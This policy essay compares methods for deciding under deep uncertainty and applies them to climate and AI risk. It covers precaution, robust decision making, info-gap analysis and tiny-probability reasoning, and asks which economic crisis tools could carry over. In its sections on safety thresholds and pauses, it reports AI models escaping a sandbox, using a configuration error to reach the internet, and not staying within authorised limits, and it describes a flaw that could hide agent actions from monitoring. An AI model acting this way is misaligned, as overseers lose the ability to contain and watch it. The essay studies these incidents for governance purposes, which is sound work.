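*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, argues for precaution where there is a risk of ruin, a loss from which recovery is impossible. If an activity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin over 1,000 rounds is 63%. Repeating it indefinitely will eventually lead to ruin, even if the risk looks worth taking each time. Taleb and his co-authors therefore want strict precaution for harm that can spread through a whole system, and ordinary risk management for harm that stays local. They would apply strict precaution to genetically modified crops, and ordinary risk management to nuclear power stations in most circumstances.

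The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support zero tolerance for ruin. Natural dangers already carry some risk of extinction, and if a danger shrinks quickly enough, humanity has a good chance of surviving it forever. People can also disagree about which harms spread. Most scientific reviews have not found the genetically modified crops now on sale to be riskier than conventional ones, so under a rule that depends on whether a harm spreads, people would still argue about which harms qualify. AI systems that can copy themselves and carbon dioxide that mixes through the whole atmosphere seem clearer cases.

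Sunstein's main objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle is that they forbid every option, because refusing to act also creates risks. Germany began closing its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident and burned more coal in their place. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A principle that forbids nuclear power because it might kill people would therefore also forbid closing the reactors. Halting AI might likewise delay medical treatments, or leave the most capable systems to less cautious developers.

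Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner allows maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, only if people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The outcomes considered must also be realistic. These conditions fit severe climate change fairly well, provided that countries replace fossil fuels slowly enough to maintain food and electricity supplies. They fit AI less well, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about the gains it could bring.

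In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the principle must be applied consistently, so that no version of it forbids the precaution it recommends. If some level of evidence is enough to restrict an activity, regulators should require the same level of evidence for the restriction's side effects. They could then no longer use an invented pandemic to offset well-supported evidence of danger from the technology, or an invented AI disaster to offset well-supported benefits.

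These replies largely answer the charge that precaution forbids everything, but they remove its main attraction, which is that it avoids judgements of probability. A regulator who asks whether an outcome is realistic, or whether the evidence for it is strong enough, is making a rough judgement of probability. Agreeing on that rough judgement is easier than agreeing on whether p(doom) is 1% or 10%, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about which outcomes are realistic.

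### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan and looks for the conditions in which the plan would fail. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with planning that relies on a best estimate of the future. RAND analysts applied the method in the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012), which the US Bureau of Reclamation carried out with the seven states that share the river.

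Analysts first agree with the people affected on what would count as failure. For the Colorado River, one such failure was the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts then list the possible actions and the things nobody can predict, and build a model that connects both to the outcomes.

Next, they test the existing plan against many possible futures. The Colorado team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. A computer then searched for conditions shared by the futures in which the plan failed. Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (18.5 cubic kilometres) and the river also had an eight-year drought in which flow averaged less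 than 13 million. Since the long-term average in the historical record was about 15 million, the system could fail in conditions hardly worse than those of the past.

Finally, the analysts change the plan and test it again. In the Colorado study, saving water in cities and on farms helped in a wide range of futures, while more expensive measures could wait until conditions worsened. States that disagreed about climate change could still accept the early steps. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that such methods can restore dialogue among experts, officials and the public.

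Since 2000 the river has averaged only a little over 12 million acre-feet a year, and in August 2021 the US government declared the first official shortage at Lake Mead. The study had correctly identified the danger, but it could not make the states agree on who should give up water.

The philosophy paper *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines robust satisficing, the norm behind the method, which favours a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. It discusses the worry that the norm may be plausible only because people implicitly bring probabilities back in. The Colorado futures show how this can happen. Of the 1,959 flow sequences, 1,244 came from a reconstruction based on tree rings and 112 from climate models, so counting failures would give the tree rings eleven times as much weight, though nobody had judged them eleven times as likely to be right. Choosing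 between plans by how often they fail has this problem, which searching for the conditions that cause failure largely avoids.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways add a timetable that depends on what happens. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out the method in 2013, drawing on Dutch water management. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough, list the measures that could replace it, and draw the possible sequences in a diagram like a metro map. They then choose first steps that don't close off routes they may need later, and decide what to measure so they know when to switch.

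A replacement takes time to build, so the decision has to come before the old measure fails:

level at which to act = level at which the measure fails − (yearly change × years needed to replace it)

Suppose a flood barrier works until the sea has risen by 90 centimetres, and a new one takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, work on the new barrier has to start when the rise reaches 60 centimetres. At 1.5 centimetres a year, it has to start at 45 centimetres.

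Britain's Environment Agency used this approach in its *Thames Estuary 2100* plan (2012) for London's tidal defences, which now protect about 1.4 million people. The agency assumed that water levels would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but it also looked for ways to cope with an extreme rise of 2.7 metres. In 2012 it could improve the existing defences, reserve land for larger ones and review ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the walls, without having to choose between these figures.

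In 2023 the agency updated the plan. It brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and set 2040 as the date for deciding what will replace or upgrade the barrier. The plan was designed to allow such changes to the timetable. The method suits the Thames because sea level rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and engineers know roughly how high a wall must be.

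### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, turns the usual question round. Planners take their best estimate, state the minimum result they need, and calculate how wrong the estimate could be before each option fails to deliver it. The robustness of choice c is

ĥ(c) = the largest error h for which c still meets the requirement

For the original table, we assume that the best estimate of the chance of ruin is 1% and that the benign state is again ten times as likely as the damaging one.

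| Expected value required | Highest chance of ruin at which proceeding is good enough | The same for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.7% | 27.7% |
| 50 | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| 70 | 5.7% | Not good enough even at 1% |

A government that needs only 30 should choose safeguards, while one that insists on 50 or more should proceed. An ambitious target can therefore be a reason to take a dangerous option. The calculation doesn't show whether a 20% chance of ruin is plausible, so planners must still judge whether either margin is wide enough.

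The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap analysis is a form of maximin that starts from one estimate and works outwards. If that estimate is badly wrong, the true value may lie far outside the range the analysis examines. This matters little for a bridge whose load engineers know to within a fifth, but a great deal for AI, where published estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of thousands and none is an obvious starting point.

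### Have planners used these methods for AI?

Researchers have mostly proposed exploratory modeling for AI rather than used it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests that think tanks generate tens of thousands of scenarios and look for those in which their policies fail. For example, they might model a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with its chip factories destroyed or intact, and under different administrations in Washington. The author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance yet.

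Researchers at RAND have applied the general idea more loosely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster however AI progresses, and keep as many options open as possible. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses four intermediate scenarios for the cost of AI accidents to argue that more resilient countries would gain an advantage over time. These scenarios illustrate the argument, but they can't replace a search for the combinations of events that would defeat it.

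Applying the method fully to AI would require a model linking policies to outcomes, which hydrologists have for Lake Mead but AI researchers lack. A simulation of 20,000 AI futures would therefore mostly show the consequences of the assumptions built into it. Simulation might still be worthwhile for questions whose mechanisms are better understood, such as the supply of chips or the screening of synthetic DNA.

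Speed and secrecy also make adaptive planning harder. If a dangerous ability doubled every six months and a law took two years to pass, legislators would have to start when the ability was at one sixteenth of the dangerous level. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* cautions that when everyone has reason to keep information secret, the warning may come only when it is already time to act. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies monitor AI abilities and state the conditions under which controls apply, which at least lets them prepare their response in advance.

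Methods such as robust decision making and info-gap analysis are not yet routine in risk management generally. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviewed 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods still dominate. It left both robust decision making and info-gap analysis out of its main classification because it focused on methods in common operational use.

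### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Even people who accept a probability may refuse to act on it if it is small enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward for his victim's wallet. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, paying him saves a thousand lives on average. If the chance is lower, he can offset that by promising to save more lives.

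The same calculation appears in serious work on extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used 10^16 as a low estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. By this standard, a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing can be better than one that is certain to save a million people.

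Distrust of tiny probabilities is not a good objection to worrying about AI in general. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity is not relying on a tiny probability, and neither is a government whose policy might lower that chance by a tenth. The problem arises when one donor or small project claims a minute effect on the risk, or when the danger itself is very speculative.

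In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed why it is hard to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous benefits. A policy with a 99.9% chance of saving ten million lives seems better than one that is certain to save a million. Each further step lowers the chance by a thousandth of itself and multiplies the lives saved by ten. After 20,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. If every step is an improvement, the last policy is better than the first by transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who disagrees must reject either one of the steps or transitivity.

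Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are even less plausible. Accepting it preserves a simple and consistent rule, but means letting remote possibilities outweigh the certain rescue of millions. The rule also fails if any outcome has infinite value, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem, because every action with some chance of that outcome then looks equally good.

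Another answer is to put an upper limit on utility, so that no promised benefit, however large, can make up for a tiny probability. But additional lives then count for less as the total grows. Suppose the value of N good lives is 1 − e^(−N/B), where B is 10 billion. Saving one more life in a world of 100 billion people would then count about 1/8,000 as much as in a world of 10 billion. If the total includes people who lived in the past, the case for preventing a famine today depends partly on how many people lived in ancient Egypt.

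People can also ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on the period people consider. Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change, 1 in 1,000 over a century, is about 1 in 100,000 a year. A government using Buffon's threshold would take this risk into account if it assessed the whole century at once, but would ignore it every year if it assessed each year separately.

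A more practical answer is to distrust extraordinary claims in proportion to their size. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Suppose most projects have effects close to zero, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates a project's effect at X, with a margin of error that is also X because larger claims usually rest on more guesswork. Combining the two gives a best estimate of

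X / (X² + 1)

A claimed effect of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

People who use Karnofsky's method cannot recognise a truly exceptional opportunity from a rough estimate, and the method assumes that very large effects are extremely rare. If the distribution of effects is fat-tailed, large claims should be discounted less. However, the method does let evidence change how much a claim is discounted. An astronomer who reports an asteroid on course for the Earth makes an enormous claim, but other astronomers can check the orbit within days. If the backers of a small AI safety project claim that it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, they can offer no comparable check, so most of the project's calculated value should be discounted.

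## Which methods of economic crisis management carry over?

A decision rule is of little use to a government that can't act on it. To manage recessions, governments have monthly indicators, exercises, insurance, automatic triggers such as tax and benefit rules, buffers such as bank capital, and permanent institutions such as central banks. Any of these could fail for climate change or AI because the warning comes too late, the instrument is too weak, or nobody can observe whether it worked.

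### A carbon budget with three or four years left

Climate scientists have an indicator that gives warning well before most of the damage. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit:

budget = (limit − warming so far − warming expected from other causes) / k

Here k is the warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide. The other causes include methane and cleaner air, because some air pollution reflects sunlight.

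*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that people had warmed the planet by 1.37°C by 2025 and were adding 0.27°C per decade. That leaves 0.13°C before warming reaches 1.5°C. At the IPCC's central value for k, 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, people could emit about 290 billion more tonnes if carbon dioxide were the only cause of warming. Published budgets are about half as large. National Sustainability News' *Three years of carbon budget left* gives 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a November estimate of 150 billion. People emit about 43 billion tonnes a year, including from deforestation, so either budget would last three or four years.

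The later estimate should be smaller, because people kept emitting. But so little of the carbon budget is left that small errors matter a lot. If the estimate of current warming is wrong by 0.05°C, the budget changes by about 110 billion tonnes, or two and a half years of emissions. Scientists can therefore tell governments that the limit is close, but not which year the world will pass it.

The carbon budget warned governments in good time, but they did too little in response. In 2018, the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying within the limit. That was about 14 years of emissions at the time. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers it impossible to keep the overshoot to 0.1°C.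 On the lowest path it assessed, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, and greenhouse gas emissions fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Countries' current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

Success is also observable, but only over several years. Carbon Brief reports that total carbon dioxide emissions grew by an average of 0.3% a year in 2016–25, compared with 1.7% in the previous decade. It expects fossil-fuel emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, largely because a conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies. Total emissions will still reach a record, partly because of peat fires in south-east Asia. Central bankers face the same problem of separating a trend from a shock, and would also deal with it by waiting for more data.

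### Economists in the fog

AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes one of the organisers, Tom Cunningham of METR, as saying "We are driving in the fog." Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

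The statement mentions mass job losses and higher living standards but not extinction. It calls for research, "guardrails" and new institutions without proposing a specific policy or a level of danger at which governments should act. People who disagree about much else can sign a text this general, so it is good evidence that economists are worried but offers little guidance on what to do.

Some of the signatories are already building better indicators. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Canaries Dashboard in June with the payroll company ADP. It uses the payroll records of 4.6 million workers to track monthly employment in jobs with more and less exposure to AI. ADP Research reported that in July, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. Employment in that age group was flat in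 the least exposed jobs.

These figures arrive quickly, but their meaning is less clear. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed. That gap is wider than the one for younger workers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports a more basic difficulty raised by Torsten Slok, which is that five competing measures of a job's exposure to AI disagree most about the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which created the dashboard, also cautions that no single study gives definitive evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

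### Why growth figures can miss the danger

Even perfect data on jobs and output could miss an existential hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030, enough to complete programming tasks that take a person five days. Yet they expected American economic growth to stay near its historical trend, about 2.5% a year in the long run. They pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing.

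The economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth was 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in 1992–2001. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%. Some mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk as reasons growth might be very different, and others doubted that GDP would still be a relevant measure.

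If they are right, growth figures would be weak evidence of whether such systems exist. Suppose growth would average 2.5% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, and varies by about two percentage points around its average for ordinary reasons. A year of 3.5% growth would raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to only about 16%. Five such years in a row would raise it to about 23%, but by then the systems would have existed for years.

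An AI system can also be dangerous before it has any customers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers run and test it. Such a model appears in the national accounts only as spending on computers and salaries, which raises GDP.

### METR's ruler was too short

An indicator can be useful without predicting when a disaster will happen. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) distinguishes slow-moving stresses, which researchers can track, from sudden triggers, which they mostly can't predict. Foresters, for example, can measure a drought without knowing where lightning will start a fire. The paper lists 14 stresses, including global heating and the spread of AI. In economics, growth-at-risk similarly measures how fragile an economy is without predicting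 which shock will hit it.

For AI, the closest thing to a drought gauge has been METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks that it has timed skilled people doing, then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length of task that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, before a correction that lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because it considers measurements of longer horizons unreliable with its current tasks.

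The time-horizon measure stops working for the best systems because too few tasks are hard enough to make them fail. Suppose a test contains only five tasks of about 16 hours, and a system completes four of them. A system with a true success rate of 50% at that length would do at least as well 19% of the time, so the result can't reliably distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a much longer one. METR can add longer tasks, but it has to pay skilled people to do them first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that horizons double roughly every four months, so doubling the length of the tasks would keep the test useful for only about four more months.

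The unemployment rate can keep tracking a downturn as it worsens, since it could in principle reach 100%, but METR's measure of AI ability stopped giving precise readings just as the systems became more dangerous. Even a precise reading would measure ability rather than danger, since a system that can work alone for a week could spend it attacking computers or securing them.

### Thresholds that the company checks itself

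Unemployment benefits go to people who lose their jobs whether or not the government has recognised a recession. AI developers have written safety policies that are meant to work in a similar way. In these "if-then commitments", a company names a dangerous ability in advance and promises specific safeguards if a model acquires it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that this arrangement is attractive because nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive.

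OpenAI's policy has two main levels, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first Critical model on 1 September. Reaching the highest level did not stop the release, which began two days later, but it led OpenAI to limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

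OpenAI instead paused training after incidents. After the sandbox escape that Heath describes, it paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks in the summer and moved resources to safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

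The pauses show that a leading company will accept some loss to stop when something goes visibly wrong. They also led to repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. But pausing after an incident works only if the first incident is small enough to survive and someone independent checks the repairs. In a separate review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

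Commercial pressure has weakened other commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it revised the policy, and Mengesha and colleagues note that any slowdown now depends on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. This is reasonable for a single company. Suppose five equally advanced companies each create a fifth of the risk. If one pauses, it falls behind the others, and the risk drops by a fifth at most, or by less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. But if all five adopt the same condition, each will wait for the others to slow down first.

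A central bank faces less of this problem, because it doesn't lose customers to another central bank when it raises interest rates. It also has legal authority over the banks it supervises. Laws can partly replace voluntary promises. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues object that these duties assume an agency able to work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage, which few governments have.

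Climate policy has a threshold, 1.5°C, but no policy response follows automatically when the world crosses it. Cooperation is even harder when a threshold is difficult to locate. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Groups tended to avoid the loss when they knew fairly precisely how much money was needed, and to fail when they didn't.

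The incentives explain why. Suppose each person would lose $15 in a disaster and a contribution costs $1. If the group is exactly one contribution short of a known threshold, contributing that dollar saves the contributor $15. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of 100 levels, the dollar lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the contributor. Scientists' estimates of climate tipping points span wide ranges, and experts disagree even more about what level of AI ability is dangerous.

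### Buffers

Bank capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, and some protections against climate change, such as cereal stocks, work the same way. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's cereal stocks equal about 30% of a year's use. In principle, that could cover three consecutive years of harvests that fell 10% short, but about half of the stocks are in China, and governments often ban exports when prices rise, as several did in 2007–08. The stocks can cover a bad year but not a permanent decline in harvests, just as bank capital can absorb losses from a recession but not losses that recur every year.

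Some buffers against AI risks are fairly easy to specify. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer from a cyberattack, a software fault or a power cut. Secure backups, protective equipment and the means to make vaccines quickly would help in many of the scenarios that worry AI researchers, and governments can test them. None of these would be enough against a system capable of removing human control, and nobody knows how large a buffer would need to be. AI risk has no unit comparable to bank capital, where a regulator can require a bank to hold $8 for every $100 it lends.

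### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Exercises can reveal gaps before a crisis does, as stress tests do for banks. They work only if the scenario resembles the crisis in the ways that matter. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as Covid-19 was. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years ahead or have an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so it can omit a novel danger from AI for lack of a credible probability estimate.

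Their alternative, published in August 2026, starts from what a government must be able to do. They built 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each group, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm, instead of picking the most likely cases. They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, a rater judges whether it would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it, then rates its effectiveness and side effects.

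The method avoids probabilities but needs many judgements, because a full table has 1,820 pairs. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and the researchers gave the ratings themselves. They call the results illustrative.

Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. Governments that disagree about the probability of disaster could therefore start with the same preparations. The exception among the rules was one that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system.

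Less encouragingly, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, so failure in any one of them would ruin the response. If each has a 90% chance of working and failures are independent, all 12 will work only 28% of the time. Raising each chance to 99% increases that to 89%. Deposit insurance can stop many bank runs by itself, but a response to a runaway AI system might depend on a dozen agencies and companies, most of which have never worked together.

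The cheapest recommendations are therefore probably the best. These are to name in advance who leads the response to each kind of crisis, and to check that officials already have working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. An exercise can show whether these people answer the phone and know their powers, but not whether shutting down the computers would stop an AI system, because that depends on abilities the system might not have yet.

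### Insurance when everyone claims at once

Insurers need losses that don't all happen at once. The Australian Treasury puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. An insurer covering 100,000 houses in different places should therefore expect about 333 fires a year and would very rarely see more than 400. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 300 chance each year of a single disaster that destroys all 100,000 houses. The average loss is the same, but the insurer would need enough money to replace every house, about 250 times as much as for 400 fires.

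Climate losses fall between these cases. A hurricane can ruin an insurer in Florida, but reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, can spread the loss across the world. According to Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes: insured losses on trend to USD 145 billion in 2025* (2025), insurance covered $137 billion of the $318 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024. Most property policies last only a year, so they cover the next storm but not the long-term rise in risk. As the risk grows, insurers raise prices or leave. Higher prices are a useful warning to people building on a flood plain, but the people who live there still bear the losses.

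One AI fault could affect thousands of customers on the same day, because they use the same few models. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Insurers can afford one very large claim, but not ten thousand claims from a single fault. Governments could cover some of those losses, as the United States does for terrorism, because they can borrow against future taxes. That would be harder in a global collapse, which would reduce every government's tax revenue at once, and impossible after extinction, when nobody would be left to make or pay claims.

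In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add the cost of the uninsurable risk to the damages for smaller accidents, because no court could punish a company after a catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model creates an expected loss of $100 million from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, and a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. Extra damages of $1 billion for that accident would make the company bear the full expected loss in advance.

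Weil's proposal keeps the incentive to prevent losses, which is the most useful feature of insurance for existential risk. But the court would have to estimate the $100 million figure, which depends on the same disputed probabilities as p(doom). The proposal would also miss any danger that comes without a smaller warning first.

### Who would be the central bank?

Governments created a scientific institution for climate change before they agreed on a policy. They founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess research and gave it no power to limit emissions. Governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to dispute the facts afterwards. The process depends on governments being willing to cooperate. In October 2026, a key IPCC meeting ended in "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026).

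The UN General Assembly created a comparable panel for AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The panel must produce an annual summary of the evidence without recommending particular policies. A yearly report suits AI much better than the IPCC's main assessments, which come every six or seven years. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and about 260,000-fold in six. But the panel lacks the IPCC's main advantage, because AI has no physical model for it to assess.

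National AI institutes are closer to the technology. Britain's, set up in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests advanced models, often before release. But companies give it access voluntarily and it can't block a model, whereas bank supervisors can demand a bank's records and order it to raise capital. Leigh's lecture lists ten members of an international network of such institutes, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. He suggests a country of Australia's size should specialise in one area, such as biosecurity or testing.

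In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "technoprudential" approach to governing AI, named after the macroprudential rules that protect the financial system as a whole. It would include a scientific body like the IPCC, a way for the United States and China to limit an arms race, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond when AI threatens to disrupt the world. They modelled the board on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009. They also wanted technology companies to help govern AI, because these companies control much of what happens in the field.

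Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, had already disputed that view of companies' power in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), a reply to an earlier essay by Bremmer. He argued that states remain far more powerful than technology firms and can tax, regulate or break them up. If he is right, a seat beside governments would give companies power they don't now have. Suleyman also ran an AI company when he made the proposal. Banks give their regulators information but don't usually vote on their own capital requirements.

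The financial model also has weaknesses. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members and relies on national regulators to carry out their agreements. Its predecessor, founded nine years earlier, did not prevent the 2008 crisis. Coordination in finance works as well as it does because each country already has supervisors, common accounts and a familiar remedy. An AI stability board would have to coordinate institutions that most countries haven't built. A UN advisory group that included Bremmer recommended the scientific panel in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage.

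National interest is a further obstacle. A country that prevents its own recession keeps most of the benefit. Suppose Australia could spend $1 billion on a measure that prevents an expected worldwide loss of $100 billion. With about 1 in 300 of the world's people, it would receive roughly $330 million of the benefit. The worldwide benefit is a hundred times the cost, but the measure fails a cost-benefit test that counts only Australia's share. Australia would gain from an agreement in which other countries did the same, but it would gain even more if the others paid and it didn't.

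### Leigh's question about the hazard rate

Officials already assess how a technology or policy affects growth and jobs, and Leigh proposes that they also assess how it affects the hazard rate. A single government could start doing this. In his framework, the hazard rate rises with the stock of dangerous capabilities and falls with the capacity for defence, so a policy can reduce it by slowing the growth of dangerous capabilities or speeding up the growth of defences.

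He remarks that a society which doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much less impressive bargain than the national accounts suggest. If wellbeing would otherwise stay constant, the future is worth one year's wellbeing divided by ρ + h, where ρ is the discount rate and h the hazard rate. A permanent rise in the hazard of Δh is then worth accepting only if wellbeing permanently rises by a proportion greater than

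Δh / (ρ + h)

Suppose the hazard doubles from 0.18% to 0.36% a year. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and γ is 1, doubling everyone's consumption raises wellbeing by about 12%.

| Discount rate for wellbeing | Rise in wellbeing needed to justify the extra risk | Is doubling consumption enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | Yes |
| 1% | 15% | No |
| 0.1% | 64% | No |

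Leigh is right that the trade-off is worse than it looks from GDP alone, because wellbeing rises by only 12% when GDP doubles. Whether it is worth accepting depends on the discount rate.

The harder problem is that nobody can measure Δh. Leigh accepts that the true risk may be well above the estimate, and that a growth path chosen using a wrong estimate may be far from the best. Sometimes it is unclear even whether Δh is positive or negative. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI found a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool while testing its own defences, and the tool's developers released corrected versions. The ability to find such flaws could also have helped an attacker. Whether it raises or lowers the hazard depends on who gets it first and how quickly others install the fixes.

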